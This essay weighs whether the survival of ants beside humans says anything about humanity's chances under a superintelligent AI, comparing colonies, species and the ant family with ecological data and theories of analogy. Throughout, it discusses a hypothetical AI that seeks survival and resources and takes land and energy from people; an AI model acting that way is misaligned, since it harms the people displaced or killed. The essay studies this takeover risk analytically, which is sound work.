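# Does the survival of ants say anything about humanity's prospects with a superintelligent AI? Colony, species or whole family

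## The anthill comparison and the reply that ants survive

Warnings about superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task, often compare humanity to ants. The comparison explains how such a system could destroy humanity without hating anyone, just as builders flatten an anthill without bearing the ants a grudge. A common reply is that ants still live on nearly all the land on Earth after thousands of years of human digging, ploughing and paving. How reassuring this is depends on whether humanity corresponds to a single colony, one of roughly 14,000 ant species, or all ants together, because their chances of surviving construction differ greatly.

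A well-known version of the warning comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered questions from Reddit users in 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted the answers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and had Hawking on its scientific advisory board. One questioner, who taught AI, complained that students thought of films about killer robots, when the real danger was the ordinary one of complex software behaving unpredictably. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented his view. He answered that the risk comes from competence, not malice, because a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people are in trouble if those goals differ from their own. He then asked the reader to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project whose reservoir will flood an anthill.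 The ants drown even though the person in charge does not hate them. Hawking urged readers not to "place humanity in the position of those ants."

A biologist asked Hawking why an AI would compete with people, since living things compete only because evolution selected them for reproduction. Hawking agreed that a designed mind could have any goals, but he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's view that a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and more resources as a step towards almost any goal. That would be bad for people whose resources it took, though how much it would take is a separate dispute. In another answer, he said that once AI systems can improve themselves, the result might be machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

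Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, told nearly the same story that October in an interview excerpted in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He began by saying that hardly anybody would stamp on an ant on a sidewalk for fun. He then turned to the hydroelectric plant, where an anthill is found in the flood zone just before the flooding. In his account, the ants are doomed because their goals are not aligned with the builder's and the builder is more powerful. He said people should design AI "so that we don't end up being those ants."

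In both Hawking's and Tegmark's versions, the flood destroys one anthill. Other colonies of the same species survive, as do all other ant species, and neither man suggested otherwise. Yet Hawking applied the lesson to "humanity" and Tegmark to "we", and neither explained why all of humanity should correspond to a single nest. Perhaps they didn't need to, because one drowned anthill illustrates their point that indifference and superior power are enough to cause destruction. But it doesn't show how far the destruction would spread.

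### The reply, step by step

People who answer the warning point out that humans have not killed all the ants and have never even tried. People kill ants when ants are inconvenient and otherwise ignore them. Ants need so little of what people want that leaving them alone is usually easier than removing them. Some who take this view ask whether people living beside a superintelligence would fare worse than ants do beside people. They grant that it would crush some of us from time to time, and they expect it to push humanity to the margins, but they think the argument that it would drive us extinct is strained.

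Written out, the ants-survive argument runs like this:

1. A superintelligent AI would stand to humanity as people stand to ants: far more powerful, with goals of its own, and indifferent.
2. People destroy ants that are in the way of a project, such as those in a valley about to become a reservoir.
3. People have nevertheless not wiped out ants.
4. The fate of ants under human power is a guide to the fate of humanity under the power of an AI.
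5. So a superintelligent AI need not wipe out humanity.

In step 2, the word "ants" refers to the inhabitants of particular nests, but in step 3 it refers to the ant family, which includes every ant species. Step 3 would be false if it were about the colony in the valley, because the reservoir wiped that colony out. Step 1 comes from the warning, which compares humanity to one colony. The conclusion follows only if humanity is comparable to the whole family, and none of the five steps gives a reason to think it is.

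This does not refute the reply. The warning also moves from one nest to all of humanity, and its defenders need to justify that step too. The reply's success also depends on how strongly one reads "need not". The survival of ants is a counterexample to the claim that a more powerful party always exterminates a weaker one, whether humanity is compared to a colony, a species or the whole ant family. But most people who bring up the ants want grounds for thinking that extinction is unlikely, and for that purpose the choice among these comparisons matters a great deal.

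### Colony, species, genus, family

A colony is one ant society. It usually begins when one or more young queens mate and start a nest of their own. Queens usually lay the eggs, while the workers forage, build, nurse and defend but do not normally reproduce. Biologists sometimes call a colony a "superorganism" because its members depend on one another for reproduction somewhat as the cells of a body do. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, compiled data on colonies across hundreds of species. In 63% of the species with data on queen numbers, colonies have a single queen, and the highest figure was 70. An anthill is only the visible part of a nest, and some colonies spread over several nests.

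A species is a set of populations that can interbreed and that have a separate line of descent from other populations. An ant species normally consists of a great many colonies. Closely related species make up a genus, whose name is the first half of each species' scientific name. For example, *Lasius claviger* and *Lasius neoniger* both belong to the genus *Lasius*. Related genera make up a family, and the family Formicidae contains all ants and nothing else. A named group at any of these levels is called a taxon. Humanity is one species, *Homo sapiens*, the only living one in its genus, and it shares its family with the great apes.

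In the first formal count of ants, in 1758, Linnaeus described 17 species. Biologists have since published more than 18,000 names at species rank, of which about 14,260 for living species and 810 for fossil species are valid today, according to *Ant systematics* (2025), a review of ant classification. *The global distribution of known and undiscovered ant biodiversity* (Kass, Guénard and colleagues, 2022) maps the ranges of 14,328 species and puts the known total at about that of birds and mammals combined. Figures above 15,000 usually include subspecies. The true number of species is certainly higher than the described number, and possibly twice as high.

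### How many colonies there are

People often say the world has billions of ant colonies. Dividing the estimated number of ants by the average colony size gives a rough check.

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) gives the best estimate for the top of that fraction. The team pooled 489 studies, estimated how many ants forage per square metre of leaf litter in each major type of habitat, and multiplied those densities by the area each habitat covers. That gave about 3 quadrillion ants (3 × 10<sup>15</sup>) on the ground. Adding tree-dwelling ants and workers that stay in the nest brought the total to 19.8 quadrillion, give or take 5 quadrillion. The total excludes larvae and queens, so it can be divided by published colony sizes, which generally count workers.

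The denominator is much harder to estimate. Bell-Roberts and colleagues found colony sizes from 7 to 14,750,000, with a median of 300 across 541 species. Dividing 20 quadrillion ants by 300 gives 67 trillion colonies, but the calculation needs the mean size of all colonies in the world, which a few enormous colonies can raise far above the median. For example, if 99 colonies have 300 workers each and one has a million, the median is 300 and the mean is about 10,300. A list of species also doesn't show which ones are common.

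*Ecological change and conflict reduction led to a social circulatory system* classes colonies of 5,000 or more workers as large. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* reports fieldwork at a site called Yale Myers, where researchers found fourteen colonies in small pieces of dead wood and another seventeen under rocks and in larger logs. The only colonies with more than 1,000 workers were among the fourteen. A worldwide mean of 5,000 workers per colony is therefore a reasonable middle guess, but only a guess. The table shows the result for several means and for low, central and high estimates of the number of ants.

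| Mean workers per colony | 1 quadrillion ants | 20 quadrillion ants | 100 quadrillion ants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 trillion colonies | 67 trillion | 330 trillion |
| 5,000 | 200 billion | 4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 100 billion |

With 20 quadrillion ants, there would be fewer than 10 billion colonies only if the mean colony had more than 2 million workers. That is very implausible, because small colonies make up most of the total even where they hold few of the ants. If 99% of ants lived in colonies of a million and the other 1% in colonies of 300, there would be about 20 billion large colonies and some 670 billion small ones.

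So "billions" is almost certainly too low, probably by a factor of a hundred or more. "Trillions" is better, though the evidence does not support anything more exact. The number of ants is also uncertain. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, traced earlier estimates, which ran from 1 quadrillion (the oldest, from a children's book that gave no calculation) to 100 quadrillion. They expect the current figure to rise, partly because a study that included soil as well as litter found around 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forest, where the litter samples had given 28 to 58. But they note that the current figure could be too high if ecologists sampled undisturbed places more often than farmland.

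A separate estimate of the total weight of ants roughly agrees with that of Schultheiss and colleagues. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) attributes to ants roughly 10% of some 200 million tonnes of dry arthropod mass in the soil, or about 20 million tonnes. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that all ants contain 12.3 million tonnes of carbon, which is about 25 million tonnes of dry mass if carbon makes up half of it. This only partly supports the figure of 20 quadrillion ants, because converting weight into a headcount requires a further guess about how much the average ant weighs.

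Estimates of colony size have a separate problem, which pushes the number of colonies the other way. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, gathered colony sizes for 1,617 species in 214 genera and warned that most of their sources counted the workers in one nest. If a colony occupies several nests, it is larger than that count, so there are fewer colonies in total. In *Polydomy in the ant Ectatomma opaciventre*, for example, researchers dug up eight of the 33 nests in a plot in Brazil and found a queen in only one. Matte and colleagues could not determine how many species in their data live this way. If the average colony had ten nests, the middle guess of 4 trillion would fall to 400 billion, which is still far more than people normally mean by "billions".

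With 4 trillion colonies and about 14,260 species, the average ant species has some 280 million colonies. Species will vary very widely around that average, and some live only on one island or mountain. But for a typical common species, losing the anthill in Hawking's valley would have no noticeable effect.

### What each match would predict

If humanity corresponds to a single ant colony, its fate depends on where the AI's projects go. A project that covered the ground humanity lives on would kill everyone. The loss of one anthill matters little to ants because there are trillions of colonies elsewhere, but there would be no other humans to start again. If the project covered other ground, humanity might hardly notice.

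If humanity is compared with a species, its survival depends on how large the AI's footprint is relative to humanity's range, the whole area where people live. The footprint is the area or resources that the AI's activity changes so much that people can no longer live there. An endemic species, found only in a single place such as an island group, can disappear because of one dam or plantation, whereas a species that lives across a continent loses some colonies and persists.

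Comparing humanity to the whole ant family gives the mildest forecast. Construction and farming destroy colonies all the time, and species can go extinct, but the family survives as long as any one of its species does. On this comparison, humanity would suffer losses, perhaps terrible ones, but some people would survive.

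## What makes one case a fair match for another

A colony, a species and the whole ant family each resemble humanity in some way, but they lead to three different forecasts for it. Choosing among them requires a way to tell which resemblances matter. The philosophers Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha offer a useful test: a resemblance matters if it has to do with why the known case turned out as it did.

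### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts with a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way about life on other planets. They orbit the sun as Earth does, several have moons, and all turn on an axis, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had living creatures too. In the ants-survive argument, the source is ants living beside people, the target is humanity living beside a superintelligent AI, and the further feature is survival.

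In 1966, Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in arguments from analogy. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the two cases, such as Earth having a moon and Mars having moons. Vertical relations connect features within one case, for example if having a moon helps a planet support life. She thought a good argument needs observable likenesses between the cases, and a causal link in the source between those likenesses and the outcome. The argument also fails if the target lacks something essential to how the source works. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's view they could no longer justify that analogy after they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

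Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve likenesses with the thirteenth, yet the argument was a good one. Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, therefore asks for less. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source, causally or not, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. Any difference that would break the connection is critical, and other differences can be ignored.

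A long list of likenesses may give an analogy no support, though textbooks often advise counting them. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of equal length do too.

A likeness can even weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars. Similarly, being as helpless before an AI as ants are before us would make our case more like theirs, but helplessness is not what has kept ants alive.

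Human indifference is a more plausible explanation for the ants' survival, but people are just as indifferent to many of the rainforest plants and insects whose habitat they clear. Indifference can therefore be only part of the explanation, and the rest has to come from the ants' own biology.

The more the argument is supposed to prove, the more explanation it needs. Reid claimed so little that the philosopher Susan Stebbing found his argument "not unplausible", though John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the planets. People who bring up the ants usually want to claim more, that humanity would *probably* survive. That claim needs a probability, which usually comes from a record of similar cases.

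### Ants, honeybees, apes and dodos

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman will die within a year. She smokes and runs marathons. Smokers her age die at a higher rate than average, and marathon runners at a lower one. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few to give a reliable rate. If it keeps adding her characteristics, the group eventually contains only her. Philosophers call the problem of choosing a group the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case, and no fact about the woman determines which set to use.

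One answer is that every probability is relative to a class. The chance of death given that someone smokes and the chance given that someone runs marathons are then separate quantities, and both figures can be correct. This removes the contradiction, but the insurer still has to charge a single premium. It can try two methods on thousands of customers and drop the one that predicts worse. Nobody can do that for humanity's survival, because there is only one humanity.

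Humanity under a superintelligent AI would be a species living beside a much stronger one. Many species have lived beside people, and some have done well while others have done badly. Ants as a family have done well, and so have honeybees in hives. Destatis, Germany's federal statistical office, cites a United Nations estimate of 101.6 million bee colonies worldwide in 2021, 47% more than in 1990. Judging by the honeybees, humanity could hope to prosper by being useful.

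But the western honeybee also lives in the wild, and a team of 14 specialists has reassessed it for the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the standard register of threatened species. Honey Bee Watch's *Wild Honey Bees Receive New IUCN Red List Status* (2025) announced that wild colonies in the European Union now count as Endangered. The team based this on an estimated decline over ten years and on evidence of threats including parasites, pesticides and interbreeding. They had too little data to decide on a status for Europe as a whole. Whether the species is a hopeful precedent or a grim one therefore depends on whether we look at colonies kept in hives or wild ones.

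The great apes are our closest living relatives, so people might expect them to be the best guide to our prospects. Every great ape species except our own is endangered or critically endangered. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a paper on diseases that people may pass to wild apes, puts the number of chimpanzees at about 1 million at the start of the 20th century and between 172,000 and 300,000 now. Chimpanzees have disappeared from 4 of the 25 countries where they used to live. Eastern gorillas declined by more than 70% over 20 years and western gorillas by more than 80%. *Adenovirus and Herpesvirus Diversity in Free-Ranging Great Apes* attributes the apes' losses mainly to hunting and to habitat destruction from mining, farming and similar activities. If humanity followed the same course, it would survive for a long time in shrinking numbers and might eventually die out.

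Some species did not survive. The dodo, a flightless bird that lived only on Mauritius, died out in the 17th century, within about a hundred years of Dutch sailors landing there. Down To Earth's *Conservation status of wild bees, butterflies and other pollinators in Europe dire* (2025) reports that the Madeiran large white, a butterfly found only on Madeira, is now officially extinct.

*Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans* describes *Homo sapiens* as the only survivor of a much larger group. Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals and other human species died out, and one hypothesis is that our own species was responsible. If it was, the species biologically closest to us fared worst, even though the gap in ability between Neanderthals and us was tiny compared with the one described in warnings about AI.

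A defender of the ant comparison can reply that these cases were chosen because they ended badly. People have lived beside an enormous number of species, including plankton and jellyfish, and most of those species still exist. That is a legitimate reference class too, but it is very broad, and the great majority of its members never compete with people for anything. The forum question *By what metric do you judge a reference class* says that people can nearly always pick a class that gives the answer they want, and offers $100 for a solution.

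### Why ants come to mind

Another problem with using ants as evidence is that people readily think of them because they are everywhere, and they are everywhere because they survived. People hardly ever choose as an example an animal that humans exterminated long ago and that left no famous story behind.

Someone who looks around the garden for an example will find a survivor whether people have wiped out 1% of the animals weaker than themselves or 90%. Finding one therefore doesn't help to tell which of these happened, or to estimate the chance that a weaker species survives. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the way someone picked the case had already fixed the result.

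Hawking and Tegmark chose the ants, so people who reply that ants have survived aren't guilty of cherry-picking. But the example is still biased toward survival, because Hawking wanted an animal whose nests every reader had seen, and any animal that familiar has survived. A warning based on the dodo would deserve the same suspicion, since the dodo is famous mainly for being extinct.

What people happen to notice can also make them too pessimistic. Honey Bee Watch describes how scientists came to assume that wild honeybees had died out completely in Europe, because few had studied wild colonies and they knew that many hives were dying. When researchers went looking, they found free-living colonies in forests, chimneys, castles and even abandoned mailboxes. People who judge by the ants in their garden may make the opposite mistake and be too optimistic.

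Biologists can still study ants to find out what has kept them going, since those causes are the same however ants became the example. Only the bare fact of their survival is such weak evidence.

### Trading with ants

When someone suggests that an advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a frequent answer is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, asked why we don't. She thinks trade creates value that people can't take by force, contrary to the usual assumption that ants have nothing to offer and that we could just take whatever they had. Killing ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs, but they could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks, drive pests off crops and look for smoke inside walls.

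She also estimated what the ants would have to be paid. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 as sugar. She raised the pay to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, and she guessed that a small cafeteria drops some 50 grams of crumbs daily. So ants could sweep the floor for about $5, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. The figures are guesses, and she did not check that a meat-ant colony has a million workers, but her point holds even if they are far off.

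In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because the two cannot communicate. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or that payment will follow, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Both sides would gain if ants could understand even a very crude message, such as that leaving the house at once would earn them a plate of honey and spare them the poison. An AI will be able to talk to people, so this main obstacle would be absent. Grace anticipated the objection that an AI's concepts might be too far above ours, and answered that "go over there and we won't kill you" requires no advanced concepts.

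In Bartha's terms, she looked for the connection in the source between the ants' weakness and the absence of trade. She found that it depended on the lack of a common language, and so she had a critical difference between the two cases. Her readers attacked this mostly by proposing other connections:

- Some thought that ants lack the flexible thinking needed to follow instructions, and that communication fails as a result. A very advanced AI might find people inadequate in the same way.
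- Others pointed to animals that do understand people. Dogs respond to commands and rewards, but people mostly own them, breed them to suit human purposes and kill the dangerous ones. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and it did not lead them to bargain fairly.
- A third group doubted that human labour would stay worth buying. Economists' theory of comparative advantage implies that a party can gain from trade even if it does everything better than its partner. But that assumes the partner continues to exist. An AI might gain more by using the land and energy that people depend on to run machines of its own, particularly if some people would sabotage the work.

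The last objection is the hardest to answer, and Grace conceded part of it in advance. She expects that AI systems will eventually do everything people can do, whereas ants still have abilities that people lack. She doubted only that this would happen as soon as AI became very powerful. She also accepted that a creature nobody can talk to is in effect useless, so the treatment of ants might still show how the strong treat the useless. She replied that even an unskilled creature is worth something if it can get out of the way when asked.

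She makes a good case that "we don't trade with ants" is a poor reason to rule out trade with an AI, but this doesn't show that trade would protect anybody. It also doesn't explain why ants have survived, since they have done so without bargaining with people. By her account, farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400, without any agreement. Speech didn't keep ants alive, but it may matter to humanity's chances in ways other than trade, above all by allowing people to organise a response.

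### Four questions for each match

Every animal in these examples is weaker and less intelligent than people, so those features cannot explain why some flourished while others died out. Four differences between the animals stand out as possible explanations. We can ask about each difference for a colony, a species or the ant family, and then for humanity.

1. **How many independent copies exist?** A copy is a part of the group that could carry it on if all the other parts died. For an ant species the copies are colonies that can produce new queens, and for the ant family they are species. Copies are independent if the loss of one does not make the loss of the others more likely. Having many of them greatly improves the odds that at least one survives.

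2. **Does anything replace a lost copy?** Between June 2024 and March 2025, according to Honey Bee Watch, commercial beekeepers in the United States lost an average of 62% of their colonies, more than 1.6 million in total. Yet the number of kept colonies has been rising in recent years, largely because beekeepers split the hives they have left. Gorillas breed slowly and nobody can divide a troop in two to make up for a bad year.

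3. **How large is the range compared with the footprint?** The dodo and the Madeiran butterfly each had one island, so trouble there was trouble everywhere. Chimpanzees have vanished from four countries and still live in others.

4. **Can one event reach every copy?** Ebola outbreaks have killed as many as 90% of the apes in some populations, as *Adenovirus and Herpesvirus Diversity in Free-Ranging Great Apes* notes. Apes in a forest that the virus never enters are safe from it. If a shared shock can reach all the forests at once, having many of them is little protection.

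The questions fit these examples because they were drawn from them, but they also have some independent support. The IUCN classifies how threatened a species is by population trend, population size and structure, and geographic range, which are much the same factors as in the first three questions. The fourth question matters most when the answers to the first three are reassuring, because a single event that reaches everywhere can overcome large numbers, fast replacement and a wide range all at once.

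## Humanity as a single ant colony

The anthill in Hawking's valley was one colony, so the most literal reading of his warning compares humanity to a single colony. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what keeps a colony going, what ends it and which ants are left afterwards.

Biologists know this in unusual detail for the red harvester ant (*Pogonomyrmex barbatus*), which gathers seeds in the desert grassland of the American Southwest. The Stanford biologist Deborah Gordon has followed the colonies on 10 hectares near Rodeo, New Mexico, since 1988. Every summer her team checks which colonies are still alive and maps the new ones. In *Rainfall, neighbors, and foraging* (2022), Sundaram, Steiner and Gordon analysed the records of 1,057 colonies, 750 of which had died.

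### From one queen to ten thousand workers

A colony begins with a mating flight. Once a year, 100 to 200 of the colonies each send out up to about 200 winged males and females, which gather in one place and mate. The males then die. Each mated queen flies off, typically about 70 metres, and digs a nest. Queens start many hundreds of nests on the site each year, but only 10 to 50 last until the next summer. Workers kill any queen that lands on their mound, and a nest dug too close to a large colony may fail because the larger colony's foragers keep the new ants from leaving.

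A colony that gets through the first year grows quickly. It has about 6,000 workers at the age of three or four and about 10,000 from the age of five, when it stops growing. Workers live only a year, so a mature colony replaces its whole workforce annually. The queen is the mother of them all, and she uses sperm stored from her one mating flight. At about five years old, the colony starts sending winged males and females on mating flights, and it can continue until the queen dies. Most of these winged ants fail too. Genetic tests on 258 colonies in 2010 showed that only about a quarter of the mature ones had ever produced a daughter colony.

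When the queen dies, the workers do not adopt another. They forage less and less because there are fewer larvae to feed, and within about a year the last worker is dead. Plants grow over the mound, and foragers from neighbouring colonies carry off the stored seeds. Laboratory observations suggest that orphaned workers sometimes lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, so the colony may still leave some descendants.

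An established colony is likely to survive any given year. The survival model that Sundaram and her co-authors fitted implies that a colony with an average amount of foraging ground has about a 2% chance of dying each year at ages one and two. The risk is about 5% a year from ages three to ten, 6% from eleven to seventeen and 9% after that. Crowded colonies die sooner. The oldest colony in the records reached age 37.

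*Shifts in Demography in Changing Ecological Conditions in a Dependent‐Lineage Population* (Glinka, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) is based on genetic samples from 407 colonies at the same site. The population consists of two genetic lineages, and the median colony lived 19 years in one and 22 in the other. Those figures are probably a little high, because the researchers could sample only colonies that were still alive. The yearly risks above imply a median nearer 15 years.

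Some other ants have shorter-lived colonies. *Life history, nest longevity, sex ratio, and nest architecture* reports that among 150 established nests of a small fungus-growing ant, 41% to 53% of the colonies died each year and the average one lasted about two years. Some species avoid the harvester ants' dependence on one queen by keeping several, and new colonies can start when part of an old one splits off. But Jaimes‐Nino and Oettler (2025), in *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, describe a single queen founding a colony alone as the original pattern in ants.

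### Why biologists call a colony a superorganism

An animal's traits normally spread if they help it leave more offspring. A sterile worker leaves none, so the traits that make her a good forager or nurse can spread only through the queen's winged sons and daughters. Biologists therefore treat the colony as the unit on which natural selection acts. According to *The sociometry and sociogenesis of reproduction in the Florida harvester ant*, selection in such insects favours whatever maximises the number of new colonies that succeed.

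The colony's life then looks much like that of a single animal. It grows by producing workers and reproduces by producing winged males and females. It replaces worn-out workers as a body replaces its skin, while the queen may live for thirty years. Some traits belong to the colony and not to any one ant. Harvester ants lose water whenever they forage, and some colonies cut back more on dry days than others do. Gordon found that in a drought, the colonies that saved water this way were more likely to have daughter colonies.

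The term fits some ant species better than others, since workers in some species regularly lay their own eggs. It fits people badly, because most people can have children and no single person is the parent of everybody else. A biologist can reasonably judge how harvester ants are faring by counting colonies and ignoring individual workers, but counting only towns is not enough to judge how people are faring.

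### How a species outlasts its colonies

More than 70% of the colonies that Gordon's team recorded have died, yet about 300 are alive on the site in a typical year. The ecologist Richard Levins described how this works in a 1969 model of insect pests in farm fields.

Imagine a landscape of sites that can each hold one colony, and let *p* be the fraction of sites that are occupied. Colonies die at a rate *e*, so deaths reduce *p* by *ep* a year. Each colony could also settle new sites at a rate *c* if all of them were empty. Only a fraction 1 − *p* are empty, so new colonies add *cp*(1 − *p*) a year. Together these give

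*dp*/*dt* = *cp*(1 − *p*) − *ep*

The fraction stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens when *c*(1 − *p*) = *e*, or *p* = 1 − *e*/*c*. If *c* is no larger than *e*, the species dies out.

If *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.05 a year, *p* settles at 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9, so colonies occupy 90% of the sites. In the table, *c* stays at 0.5 and the loss rate *e* rises.

| Loss rate *e* per year | Sites occupied | Colonies lost per 100 sites each year |
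|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the loss rate from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers occupancy only from 90% to 80%, because dead colonies leave empty sites for new queens. The value of *c* is only an illustration, but a loss rate of 0.05 is realistic for harvester ant colonies aged three to ten years. At that rate, 300 colonies need 15 new ones a year to keep the number steady, which is within the 10 to 50 that Gordon's team sees.

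The species also recovers quickly from a single disaster. In the model by Levins (1969), the difference between *c* and *e* measures how fast *p* returns to its resting level. With the first row's figures, if a disaster killed 99 of every 100 colonies and left 0.9% of the sites occupied, colonies would again hold nearly half of the sites about ten years later.

The outlook is much worse without replacement. A colony with no neighbours and a constant loss rate *e* has a chance of exp(−*et*) of lasting *t* years. For *e* = 0.05 and 20 years, that is exp(−1), or 37%. Having many colonies only delays extinction. If 300 of them faced this risk independently and never founded new ones, the chance that at least one remained would be 87% after a century and about 1% after two. The real chances would be lower, since no harvester queen lives to be 100. A species lasts because new colonies keep replacing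 the dead ones.

The outcome also depends on whether a disaster empties a site or removes it. A queen can settle burned ground the next summer, but she can't settle the bottom of a reservoir. If construction permanently removes a fraction *h* of the sites, only 1 − *h* − *p* of them are empty and usable, and the resting level falls to *p* = 1 − *h* − *e*/*c*. With the same rates as before, permanently losing half the sites leaves 40% of the original number occupied. Losing 90% of them wipes out the species even though a tenth of its habitat is untouched, because too few queens find a free site to make up for ordinary deaths.

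*A probabilistic approach to dispersal in spatially explicit meta-populations* points out that Levins assumed infinitely many identical sites, all equally easy to reach from one another. But harvester queens travel only some 70 metres, and a small group of colonies can die out by bad luck. In the model, a population also returns to its resting level from any number of survivors, however small, provided colonisation outpaces loss (Amarasekare 1998, *Allee Effects in Metapopulation Dynamics*). An Allee effect, which is a disadvantage of being rare, such as trouble finding a mate, can prevent that recovery.

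A harvester ant queen at Gordon's site has to mate with males of both genetic lineages, because males of the other lineage father her workers and males of her own father her new queens. Glinka and colleagues found that the rarer lineage had shrunk from 39% of the colonies in 2011 to 25% in 2023. If it vanished from the area, the more common lineage could not persist there either.

The model also treats each colony's death as independent of the others, although a drought hits all the colonies at once. In Glinka and colleagues' sample, the number of new colonies per possible parent peaked at about 0.3 in 2019 and had fallen below 0.05 by 2022. In 2022 and 2023, 7% to 10% of the colonies died each year, more than were replaced by new ones, so the number of colonies fell.

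In 2000, Gordon's team mapped 55 colonies of another ant at the site, *Novomessor cockerelli*. Only 20 of them were active in 2004, and from 2008 to 2012 the site had no colonies of the species. A few appeared again in 2013, presumably founded by queens from outside the site. The species could return after its local extinction because it still lived elsewhere.

### If humanity is one colony

If all of humanity corresponds to a single colony, there is no second humanity to resettle the Earth, so the formula for the isolated colony applies. A constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction would give humanity a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Nobody knows the true rate, and people can try to lower it.

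Comparing humanity to a single anthill understates how permanent human extinction would be. When a harvester colony dies, neighbouring foragers take over its ground, and a young queen may dig there the following year. A few years later the valley looks much as it did, but no similar recovery would follow the loss of humanity.

In another respect the comparison is too harsh. The death of a queen can doom a colony of 10,000 healthy workers, because none of them can replace her. No human being is indispensable in that way. If a disaster killed most people, the survivors could still have children, teach them and rebuild, perhaps even if only a small group remained.

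The value of this advantage depends on what the AI does next. Survivors of a plague can rebuild once it ends. A superintelligent AI that had taken land and energy for its own projects would probably keep using them. Human survivors would then need somewhere else to live, and they would be no safer there if the projects kept expanding. The ability to rebuild protects humanity if the catastrophe ends or stops short of where survivors live, but if it reaches everyone, humans do as badly as ants.

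### If each town is a colony

The ants-survive argument is stronger if each town, or each people, corresponds to a colony and humanity to the species. This is probably closer to what people mean when they say that an AI might crush some of us from time to time. Humanity is then made up of many groups that can replace one another, since people from one town can settle the ruins of the next. Losing any one town would not bring extinction much closer.

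But the fraction of occupied sites is a very poor measure of how many colonies have died. In the table, raising the loss rate from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers occupancy only from 90% to 80%, but it raises the number of colonies that die each year from 4.5 to 8 per 100 sites. At the higher rate, 160 colonies die per 100 sites over twenty years without the species going extinct.

The same arithmetic is much worse when the members are people. There are about 8 billion of us, so an AI that killed 1% would kill 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Humanity would still have survived in the sense that ants do. If towns and everyone in them died at the same rate as middle-aged harvester ant colonies, about 5% a year, 400 million people would die in the first year. A species with enough births elsewhere could sustain such losses indefinitely.

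A worker ant that drowns in a reservoir would have died within the year anyway, and the colony would have replaced her. A person who dies in a flooded town loses decades of life, and the birth of someone else's child in another town doesn't make up for that loss. When a people disappears, its language and customs disappear too, even if newcomers later move into the houses.

Defenders of the ants-survive argument already accept some deaths. Under this comparison, their claim that an AI need not wipe us out is reasonable as long as the destruction stays local and others can resettle the ground. But a person who is reassured by that claim is likely to care about their own chances too. Those depend on what happens to their town, and the survival of the species is almost no evidence of that.

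### What surviving as ants do is worth

Many people who worry about AI are concerned with more than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a permanent world order that leaves them without a future worth having. Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "existential risk", uses it to cover premature extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable development.

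These definitions classify outcomes differently from the ants-survive argument. The death of 80 million people would be a horror, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the rest recovered and flourished. Even if nobody died violently, a future could be an existential catastrophe if people were permanently limited to land an AI had no use for and had no say in what it did. They would then be much like ants today, which live where people leave them room and have no influence over where people build dams.

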